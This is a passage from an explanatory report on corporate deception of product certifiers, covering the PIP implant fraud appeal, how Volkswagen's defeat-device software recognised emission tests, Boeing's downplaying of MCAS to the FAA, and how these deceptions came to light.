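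At his appeal hearing, Mas insisted that his home-made gel was harmless and said he still did not understand the charge of fraud, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Even if he was right about the gel, he had declared one product and sold another. On 2 May 2016 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld his sentence and the finding that he had defrauded TÜV Rheinland. It also banned him permanently from working in health care and from running a company. The other four executives received sentences of up to three years, and Couty had to serve one year in prison, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Cour de cassation rejected Mas's further appeal in September 2018 because he had filed his written arguments too late, which made the conviction final. A separate investigation into involuntary homicide and injury was still open at the time of the 2016 judgment.

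## Software that recognises the test: Volkswagen's diesel cars

Unlike PIP, which had to clear the cheap silicone out of its factory before each audit, Volkswagen had nothing to remove, because the diesel cars it submitted for testing had the same engines and software as the ones it sold. A customer who repeated the official test on a new car would have seen it pass. On the road, however, the software weakened the emission controls, so the second of the four assumptions was false. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), and those with the larger engine emitted up to nine times the limit.

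### What clean exhaust costs a diesel car

A diesel engine injects fuel into air it has already compressed. The two mix unevenly, so the engine produces soot as well as NOx. Carmakers can reduce these pollutants in several ways, each with drawbacks.

Exhaust gas recirculation makes the engine produce more soot, which collects in a filter. About every 500 km, the engine must run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to burn the filter clean. The extra soot also wears the filter out sooner. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the standard was 120,000.

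A NOx trap fills up within 30 to 300 seconds. To purge it, the engine runs on extra fuel for 2 to 10 seconds, which increases fuel consumption and soot. Larger engines usually inject a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust instead. This works better than a trap, but the car needs another tank, which someone has to refill. According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's plea agreement, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, reduced the dose on the road so the tank could stay small. This left more room in the boot and let the car go further between services.

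These costs depend mostly on how long the controls run at full strength. An official test takes about half an hour, so a car that met the limits only during tests would avoid nearly all of the costs.

### A test that anyone can download

For the official test, a technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and drives it at a speed prescribed for each second. The main American cycle, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. The EPA publishes its driving schedules as plain text files. This is fair to manufacturers and lets any laboratory repeat a test, but engineers can also see exactly what their software would have to recognise.

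A modern car needs no special equipment to recognise the test. Its engine control unit, a computer, continually reads the speed, temperatures, air pressure and accelerator position to control fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. The car can also sense other peculiarities of the test, such as a steering wheel that nobody turns.

### The acoustic condition

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, is the most detailed public account of Volkswagen's software. The researchers studied a control unit made by the German supplier Bosch. Bosch wrote the software, and each carmaker adapted it by setting numerical constants. The researchers relied partly on Bosch documents that circulate among car tuners. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but the key parts matched the code.

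The documents call the test-recognition function the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being the carmaker. Its result is a single variable, which is 1 for test settings and 0 for normal driving. In the versions with distance checks, it works as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure. In one version the temperatures had to lie between −50 and 140 °C and the pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost every start meets these conditions, and the variable becomes 1.
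2. As the car drives, the software tracks the distance covered and the time since the car first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compares the distance with several pairs of curves. Each pair forms a corridor, giving the least and the greatest distance that the car could have covered by that time in a particular test.
4. If the car leaves a corridor, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive, even if the car later comes back inside.
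5. Once the car has left every corridor, the variable becomes 0 and the engine switches to its road settings.

The software also left test mode after a set number of engine revolutions, or a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough. The corridors first appear in documents from May 2007. The software had five at first, seven by early 2009 and ten in some later versions.

Three of the ten corridors had a steering check. If the driver held the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled out the corresponding tests. These corridors were much wider than some of the earlier ones, and one matched ten test cycles. A wide corridor also matches many ordinary trips, so checking distance alone would often have left the car in test mode on the road.

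Other parts of the software used the variable to choose between two sets of engine settings. In test mode, for example, the software added a fixed correction to the small fuel injections that precede the main one, while on the road the correction depended on engine speed. The variable could also change the amount of recirculated exhaust, and by 2009 it was connected to the modules for fuel pressure, the soot filter and the smoke limit.

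Felix Domke, one of Contag's co-authors, had earlier found the switch in his own Volkswagen Sharan. He explains in *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) that he bought a similar control unit on eBay for about €150, extracted its code and logged data from his car on a dynamometer. When the car left the European test cycle, the AdBlue dosing stopped at once. Domke cautioned that the car did inject some AdBlue in road mode, though he had not measured how much.

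### A motorway drive and a slow city drive

The FTP-75 covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds, not counting a ten-minute stop with the engine off, according to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions. The top speed is about 91 km/h. DieselNet's *FTP-72 (UDDS)* gives the distance covered in the first 505 seconds as 5.78 km. The table compares the cycle with two cars that drive at constant speed from the start.

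| Driving time | Official cycle | Steady 110 km/h | Steady 34 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 s | 5.8 km | 15.4 km | 4.8 km |
| 1,372 s | 12.0 km | 41.9 km | 13.0 km |
| 1,877 s | 17.8 km | 57.4 km | 17.7 km |

Contag and colleagues found that one of Volkswagen's corridors followed the FTP-75 to within 4.2 km. Suppose its upper edge was always 4.2 km above the distance covered in the test cycle. The cycle covers 5.78 km in its first 505 seconds, so the edge would be no higher than 9.98 km during that time. A car at 110 km/h covers 9.98 km in 327 seconds, so it would leave the corridor within about five and a half minutes. It would leave a tighter corridor sooner. The engine might still not switch then, because the car also had to leave a much looser corridor that the software used for the American highway test.

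The car at 34 km/h never stops, whereas a car in the test stops repeatedly. But the software compared distances, not speeds, and the distance this car has covered is within about a kilometre of the official cycle's at all three times in the table. A car driven slowly through a city might therefore stay in test mode for a whole trip.

### Why detection may be wrong in one direction

A car that stayed in test mode on the road did Volkswagen little harm. It used its emission controls more than the company wanted, but no regulator would have complained. A car that switched to road settings during an official test, however, could fail and prompt an investigation. The designers therefore had the car start in test mode and leave it only when something ruled out a test. The software could be inaccurate as long as it never mistook a test for ordinary driving.

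With that tolerance for error, a crude signal can be enough. Contag and colleagues describe an earlier case, in Cadillacs that General Motors built from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time were run with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be in a test. When it was on, the engine received a richer fuel mixture, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. Many drivers must have had the air conditioning off and received the clean settings, but the scheme still worked. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

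The researchers also found a timer in the Fiat 500X, a small diesel SUV with a NOx trap. Its software had two sets of rules for purging the trap, one labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules allowed a purge to start only during the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. Once the car reached either limit, it purged the trap less often. The European test lasted about 20 minutes, so it ended before the time limit.

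In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to operate emission controls only during one. A timer is consistent with the literal wording of this statement, because it detects nothing about the laboratory and runs on every drive. If the company knew about the timer, the statement looks like a half-truth. Under the High Court's definition of a defeat device, a timer set to expire soon after the test ends might also count as sensing the test's boundary.

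### Searching hundreds of software versions

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to find out how widely Volkswagen had used the corridors. It examines firmware, the software stored in a control unit, without running it. It looks for code that reads two curves at the same point in time and checks whether the distance driven lies between them. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published test cycles. The researchers ignored the last tenth of each cycle because some corridors closed shortly before the end of a test, when switching modes would hardly have affected the result.

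In their introduction, the researchers report analysing 926 firmware images, or copies, but their detailed results list 963 attempted and 924 completed. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 of the analysed images, or 44 per cent. In 333 of these, at least one corridor was active, and in the other 73 the manufacturer had set the curves so that no drive could match them. In 247 images, the researchers also confirmed automatically that the acoustic condition influenced the settings for exhaust recirculation. The analysis took less than two minutes per image on average.

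The images came from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car tuners, so the 44 per cent is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen cars with a defeat device. CurveDiff recognises only this type of device, and the researchers found the Fiat timer by hand. Some of the images with active corridors date from October 2016, a year after Volkswagen's public admission. An active corridor does not prove that the cars still polluted more on the road, because other conditions can affect what the engine does.

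The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch created both the Volkswagen and the Fiat devices, which the carmakers then enabled. Domke later examined dozens of other engine programs with Karsten Burger, a court expert. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, they report that courts ruled more often than not that the suspicious functions were defeat devices.

### Objections and approvals, 2006 to 2013

Volkswagen agreed to the statement of facts when it pleaded guilty and promised not to contradict it in court, so the statement is strong evidence against the company. The individuals it describes, identified only by letters, did not agree to it. The statement also defines "supervisors" as employees below the management board, so it leaves open what the board knew.

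In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a 2.0-litre diesel for the United States, where stricter NOx limits would take full effect in model year 2007. Managers realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would buy. Engineers borrowed the idea of a two-mode engine from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating and absolutely could not be used for the American project in its existing form.

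That autumn other engineers objected too, with their supervisors' support, and at a meeting in November they explained the software and its purpose to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In October 2007, after another heated meeting, his successor also approved the project, knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. The first of these cars went on sale as model year 2009.

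In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road and overstressing the exhaust system. In July they explained this to the new head of engine development and a quality control manager, using a document that showed how the software worked. Both managers told them to destroy the document.

The engineers then reversed the default, so that the cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode when the software recognised a test. This must have made recognition more demanding, since a car could now fail a test that its software missed. To make recognition more reliable, the engineers activated the steering-angle check. Some employees again raised concerns and asked their superiors for a decision. In April 2013 the same head of engine development, by then responsible for engines across the company, authorised it.

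Volkswagen installed the new function in new cars, and in cars already on the road when owners brought them in for maintenance. Employees told regulators and customers that the 2014 software update would improve the cars. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in Passat firmware dated December 2014, when California's regulator was already asking why the cars polluted so much on the road.

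### What the certification papers stated and omitted

The test results in Volkswagen's applications to the EPA could be genuine, since the cars did pass the tests. The applications included a signed statement that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the emission controls would not cause pollution that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards allowed. The statement also said that the company had tested its vehicles in accordance with good engineering practice. Company representatives certified for each new model year that the cars met American standards, and the engines carried labels with the same claim when they went through customs.

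The applications had to list every device that could alter the emission controls, but they did not disclose the defeat device. In meetings with the EPA and its Californian counterpart, employees described the diesel technology in detail but did not mention that the engine needed the software to pass. The managers knew that the regulators would refuse certification if they learned of the software. In November 2015 Audi admitted to the EPA that its 3.0-litre cars had at least three undisclosed devices that could alter the emission controls, and that one of them was a defeat device.

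In the papers, Volkswagen reported accurate results, gave false assurances and concealed a fact. The accurate results probably made the rest more credible, because an official who repeated the test would have confirmed them.

### What a road test can and cannot reveal

Like the hypothetical heater with the power-control chip, a car with this software passes every test its designers anticipated, so repeating those tests does not expose the deception. Better instruments do not help either, because the exhaust is clean during the test. The regulator has to test the car in a way its designers did not anticipate, or inspect the software.

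One way to do this is to drive the car on a road with portable measuring equipment. The driver turns corners, climbs hills and responds to traffic, so the car soon departs from the published cycle. In the West Virginia University tests that eventually exposed Volkswagen, two of its cars passed in the laboratory but emitted far too much NOx on the road. A week after publicly accusing the company in September 2015, the EPA said it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks.

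A road test still covers only the conditions in which someone drives. The West Virginia tests all began with a warm engine, according to ICCT (2014), so they did not measure cold-start emissions. NOx was generally highest on hilly rural roads and lowest on fast, fairly flat highways, so a tester who used only the highway would have underestimated the problem. A short trip might end before a timer like Fiat's expired, and a slow city drive might stay inside one of Volkswagen's corridors, at least in versions without the steering check.

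If regulators turn the road test into a standard procedure, with a fixed range of temperatures and a minimum length, manufacturers can design for those limits as well. Varying the test unpredictably makes this harder, but it also makes results harder to compare between cars, and allowing that comparison is the main reason for having a fixed cycle.

A very high reading on the road may have an innocent cause. The parties in the English group litigation also agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the approval test, so exceeding them on the road was not in itself a breach.

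### The court cases up to 2026

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees had destroyed documents. The company agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Under sentencing guidelines, the minimum criminal fine was about $17 billion. The Justice Department took off about 20 per cent for cooperation and gave credit for $11 billion that Volkswagen had promised to car owners and to a fund for reducing NOx pollution.

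German courts took longer to convict individuals. Rupert Stadler, a former chief executive of Audi, received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in June 2023 after admitting his role, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who led diesel engine development from 2007 to 2011, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that the other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts were not final at the time.

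The court separated the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, because of his health, and the case was still suspended in May 2025. Prosecutors allege that he knew about the illegal software by May 2014, but he denies responsibility. By May 2025, Volkswagen estimated the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion.

Some German proceedings continued into late 2026. In October an appeal court in Celle ruled that the procedure shareholders had used to approve a 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and Stadler was invalid, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). In November Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reported a new attempt to hold another fraud trial.

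In England, Volkswagen is among the defendants in the wider group litigation, but the 20 sample cars in the 2025–26 trial came from other manufacturers. In October 2026 the judge refused the owners permission to appeal against her July ruling (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly instead (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

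## Leaving the hazard out: what Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Part of the FAA lacked an accurate description of one function of the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The aircraft the FAA examined was the same one that airlines later flew, and its software behaved the same way in tests as in service. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed believed that MCAS operated only in an extreme manoeuvre at high speed, but Boeing had extended it to almost the whole speed range before they published their decision. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, both after false sensor readings activated MCAS, and all 346 people on the two flights died.

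Much of what follows comes from the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing. The company admitted these facts and promised not to dispute them if the case went to court. The two employees whose conduct the statement mainly describes, Mark Forkner and Patrik Gustavsson, were not parties to the agreement.

### What MCAS did and why Boeing extended it

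The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Their size and position tended to make the aircraft's nose pitch up in a wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew at about 60 to 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Passenger flights do not include such turns, but the FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in one. MCAS corrected this by automatically adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

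Test flights in early 2016 revealed another problem, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site that reviewed internal Boeing documents. As an aircraft slows towards a stall, where the wings lose lift, the pilot should have to pull harder and harder on the controls. With its flaps up, the MAX stalled more abruptly than the NG, and the force needed on the controls fell to little or nothing. By the end of March the programme's leaders had approved extending MCAS to lower speeds. It could now operate from about Mach 0.2 to 0.8 whenever the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was high enough.

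Aircraft mostly fly slowly around take-off and landing, when pilots have little height to recover from a dive. The new version could also push the nose down much more strongly. MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor, so one false reading could now set it off on an ordinary flight.

After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the malfunction pilots would face, without naming MCAS. The stabiliser could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with their trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they let go, and it would keep recurring until they used two cut-out switches. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but in late 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and failed to recover. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, according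 to *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), a court filing by relatives of the crash victims that cites a congressional investigation.

It is unclear whether the MAX needed MCAS. The Air Current quotes the head of the European regulator, who said after test flights that the aircraft was stable without it. The FAA replied that, without MCAS or some other remedy, the MAX would have broken the rules on control forces.

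### Two groups at the FAA

The FAA had to decide whether the MAX met airworthiness standards and how much extra training NG pilots would need to fly it. Groups with separate staff and managers made these two decisions. Certification engineers and flight-test staff assessed the design, and the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) set the training by comparing the MAX with the NG.

The AEG chose from five levels, A to E. At level B, pilots generally took a computer or tablet course that they could finish in hours. Level D generally required a full-flight simulator. The AEG published its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also specified information that Boeing had to include in manuals and training materials.

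Boeing was divided the same way. A team of technical pilots under Forkner informed the AEG, and another group informed the FAA's design staff. Forkner flew simulators, checked that they behaved like the aircraft, and recommended what pilots should learn. He was neither a test pilot nor an engineer, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. So the AEG would normally learn of an engineering change only if Boeing's engineers told Forkner's team and the team passed it on.

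### The value of avoiding a simulator

Level B was a stated objective of the MAX programme. Airlines that needed simulators would have to buy them for millions of dollars each or send pilots elsewhere to use one, and would lose revenue while the pilots trained. Boeing estimated that providing simulator training would cost $243.6 million, and the Justice Department later used this figure to calculate the company's fine.

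Staff also heard repeatedly that Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines, its largest 737 customer, at least $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. A Southwest executive told The Air Current that the clause was copied from an older contract and that the sum was trivial compared with what was at stake.

The larger concern was competition from Airbus. Before the MAX, Boeing had considered designing a new aircraft. Its strategists feared that the company could then lose as much as 30 per cent of its market share, because airlines that had to retrain pilots and replace manuals anyway might switch to Airbus instead. An updated 737 would keep those customers only if it was cheap for NG operators to adopt.

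Forkner felt this pressure. In December 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In March 2017, soon after the FAA certified the MAX, he told colleagues that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training.

### A new function under an old name

Boeing had worried about the effect of MCAS on pilot training long before the extension. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, emailed managers about concerns that MCAS could endanger level B. Staff met in June to discuss a solution. According to the minutes, emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that helps pilots when they fly by hand.

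A few hours later, an employee recorded that the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA under delegated certification had agreed. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, later described this as a plan to downplay MCAS to anyone outside Boeing.

The description was arguably accurate, since both functions adjust the stabiliser while a pilot flies by hand. But the minutes show that Boeing chose it so that regulators would pay less attention, which makes it a good example of a half-truth.

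The way Boeing presented MCAS seems to have kept the FAA from focusing on it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020), the department's internal watchdog, compiled a timeline of the certification. Drawing on that timeline, Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned the new software at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other differences. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Inspector General's finding that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it as a modification of Speed Trim.

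The FAA's procedure made this easier. In a second report, in 2021, the Inspector General found that when a company updates an older aircraft, the FAA relies on the company to identify the significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not focus on it. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reports that Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

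*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be flawed. Later in 2020, Congress passed a law that strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose safety-critical information.

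### How MCAS disappeared from the training report

In June 2015, Mark Forkner and other Boeing employees told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could operate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was correct at the time. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's leaders approved extending MCAS to low speeds, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual, according to congressional investigators cited by The Air Current.

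The AEG provisionally set training at level B on 16 August, without knowing about the extension. In an email that day, Forkner noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November, discussing a different flight-control change, he warned colleagues that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to level B.

Five days later, Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS seemed to come on at low speed. He messaged Gustavsson that it was now active down to Mach 0.2 and "running rampant". Gustavsson replied that they would have to update the description of Speed Trim. Forkner wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but Gustavsson said it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing's lawyers found the messages after the first crash, while collecting documents for a criminal investigation.

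Gustavsson was right about the 2015 briefing, since Forkner had believed what he said. According to the statement of facts, the deception began after the two men had learned of the change:

- An AEG employee asked Forkner about the simulator session, and he did not mention what he had discovered about MCAS.
- Forkner asked a senior Boeing engineer about MCAS, who confirmed that it could operate outside high-speed wind-up turns.
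- On 17 November the AEG emailed Forkner, Gustavsson and a colleague a draft of its report. Boeing's edits of 22 November included Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope".
- On 17 January 2017 Forkner reminded the AEG to make the deletion, giving the same reason.

The AEG agreed. Its final report, dated 5 July 2017, required no more than level B and did not mention MCAS. The manuals and training materials of U.S. airlines did not mention it either.

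After the Lion Air crash, Gustavsson told an AEG employee that he had not previously known about the extension. Boeing also told the AEG in a presentation that they had "discussed and agreed on" the removal of MCAS. This was true, but Gustavsson did not disclose that the AEG had agreed based on an outdated description.

### Which FAA staff knew

Boeing has never accepted that it hid the extension from the whole agency. It said in a statement reported by the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) that it had informed the FAA "multiple times" and that FAA staff had observed MCAS in flight tests. The Justice Department found that Boeing had told the FAA staff responsible for airworthiness, but not the AEG.

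The Inspector General's timeline shows that the information did not reach everyone on the airworthiness side either. Courthouse News reports that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, while certification engineers and training officials said they did not. The Columbian reports that the engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not know MCAS had become more powerful.

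| FAA staff | Their task | Before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Flying the MAX before certification | Knew of the extension |
| Certification engineers | Reviewing the design and safety assessment | Said they did not know |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training | Did not know |

One likely reason is that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports. A test pilot may learn from a flight that a function has changed, but an engineer who works from documents won't know unless the change is documented or the pilot mentions it.

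### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner is the only person prosecuted over the MAX. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on six counts. Two alleged false statements about an aircraft part, and the judge dismissed them because MCAS was not a "part" under the relevant statute, according to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by his lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin. Boeing had conceded in its own agreement that MCAS was a part. The other four counts were for wire fraud and alleged that he had cheated Boeing's airline customers by hiding information from the FAA.

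Stacey Klein, who led the FAA's work on MAX training, testified that she relied on Forkner to tell her about design changes, Courthouse News reported. She said he lied to her and kept insisting that pilots would never encounter the conditions in which MCAS activated. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner called him some time after the simulator session, and that he confirmed to Forkner that MCAS had been extended to low speed.

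The defence argued that Forkner did not know about the extension until after the Lion Air crash. His lawyers pointed out that no email, text or memo recorded the call with Loffing. They also showed that Boeing's engineers kept sending his team a document that still described the original MCAS. Their only witness, the Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, said that Forkner had reported the simulator incident as a malfunction and that the real MCAS could not have activated in the conditions being simulated. On 23 March 2022, the jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

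Some FAA officials had also tried to stop the prosecution. *FAA*, a Bloomberg report by Levin, describes a presentation they gave to prosecutors after the indictment. The officials called Forkner a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had caused the crashes by failing to recognise how much damage one faulty sensor could do. They wrote that no amount of training could solve this non-compliance.

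### Deception or a failure to pass on information

The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, so Forkner may still have known about the extension. His messages give the lower limit of MCAS as Mach 0.2, the correct figure for the new version. This is hard to explain if he had seen only a random glitch, although the simulator might have had both the new software and an unrelated fault. If Loffing's recollection of the call is accurate, Forkner's later reminder to delete MCAS was deceptive.

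Boeing's admission adds less evidence than it might seem to. The company had reason to accept an account that blamed two technical pilots, because the same agreement said that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct and that few employees had taken part. Boeing also signed the agreement before anyone had cross-examined the witnesses.

Alternatively, Boeing's engineers, who knew about the extension and told some FAA staff, may not have told the technical pilots whose job was to inform the AEG. The messages partly support this reading. Gustavsson's first reaction was that they needed to update a manual, and he complained that nobody had told them. Forkner's March 2016 request to remove MCAS from the manual could then also have been innocent, even though he sent it just after the extension was approved. The Justice Department dated the conspiracy only from November.

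Even if Forkner did not knowingly hide the extension, Boeing's conduct would not be innocent. The 2013 minutes record a group of employees deciding to make a new function sound familiar to limit scrutiny and training. The evidence for this deliberate policy is considerably stronger than the evidence against Forkner. The policy also made a later breakdown in communication more likely, since neither Boeing nor the FAA would normally spend much time on updates to something presented as a minor addition to Speed Trim.

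The FAA officials were right that the crashes had an engineering cause, but the AEG could still have been deceived. Their argument matters more to the fourth assumption, that the maker has disclosed the hazards it knows of. Boeing knew that MCAS worked at low speed and that one test pilot had reacted slowly. Its engineers may not have understood that these facts, together with the single sensor, made the aircraft dangerous, so a duty to disclose known hazards might not have produced a warning. If Boeing had been required to disclose every change to the flight controls, it would have had to report the extension of MCAS to low speed whether or not anyone there thought it was dangerous.

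### The families' account

Ryan and colleagues asked the court to replace the official account with a broader one. They said the conspiracy began in May 2013, the month of Teal's email, and included other employees and Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes.

Their evidence against Muilenburg mostly concerns the period after the Lion Air crash. In mid-November 2018, Muilenburg and other senior executives learned that a Boeing review board had classified unintended MCAS activation as an "airplane safety issue" and that engineers were redesigning the software. Muilenburg then suggested leaving the redesign out of a press release. The published version assured passengers that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. In January 2019 the company's lawyers told him about Forkner's messages, but he did not look into them further. This evidence supports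 an allegation that he concealed the danger between the crashes, but it has little bearing on the AEG's report, which had appeared 16 months before the press release.

The families also argued that the deception caused the crashes. They said that if the AEG had known about the extension, it would have required simulator training, regulators in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have followed its example, and the pilots would have known how to respond. In October 2022 the judge in the Boeing case, Reed O'Connor, held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families, which gave them rights as crime victims. The FAA officials' presentation is evidence against the families' argument, since the officials did not think training could make up for the design.

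The two sides also disagreed about how much Boeing had gained. The Justice Department counted only the $243.6 million saved on simulator training. The families multiplied an estimated profit of $7.9 million per aircraft by the 330 MAX jets delivered by the end of 2018, which gives about $2.6 billion. Their figure implausibly assumes that Boeing would have sold no MAX jets if simulator training had been required. But the department's figure leaves out the profit from any orders Boeing might otherwise have lost to Airbus, and keeping those orders was Boeing's main reason for wanting level B. The true gain is probably between the two figures.

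### The criminal case against Boeing, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and then drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The department did not require an independent monitor, partly because other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the extension of MCAS.

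On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug came off a 737 MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell recounts in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

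The Department of Justice then signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025, shortly before the trial was due to start. Boeing agreed to pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors said that the deal secured immediate benefits and avoided the uncertainty of a trial, ch-aviation (2025) reported. In the 2021 agreement, the department had blamed two technical pilots, but in the new one it said that the company had deceived the AEG "through its employees".

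O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, and some of the families asked the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to intervene. The court refused on 31 March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, it held that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal. It also held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families' challenge to that agreement no longer mattered. The court declined to rehear the case in May and issued its final order on 18 June. The department's record, last updated in July 2026, lists no further proceedings. Boeing has therefore admitted to the conspiracy but has not been convicted of it.

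## How the deceptions were discovered

The certifier's routine checks did not expose the deception in any of the four cases. People outside the company noticed that the product was failing, or polluting far more than it should, and someone then had to find out why. Proof of deception came later, from containers of raw material, an employee's admission or internal documents.

### Ruptured implants and photographs of containers

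French health professionals must report serious incidents with medical devices to the regulator, Afssaps. They reported 5 ruptures of PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009, according to Afssaps and the Directorate-General for Health.

The increase was slow to attract attention. Afssaps needed sales figures to calculate rupture rates, and manufacturers supplied these several months into the following year, so it did not analyse the 2008 data until mid-2009. PIP did not look exceptional even at the end of that year. Health professionals had reported ruptures in 0.107 per cent of the PIP silicone implants sold in France since 2000, compared with 0.121 per cent for Sebbin, another French manufacturer. PIP itself had reported many more ruptures, which brought its rate to 0.61 per cent. Afssaps attributed this to over-reporting, because only two of the other seven manufacturers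 reported incidents at all. The figures were indeed not comparable, but this led Afssaps to set aside the most alarming one it had.

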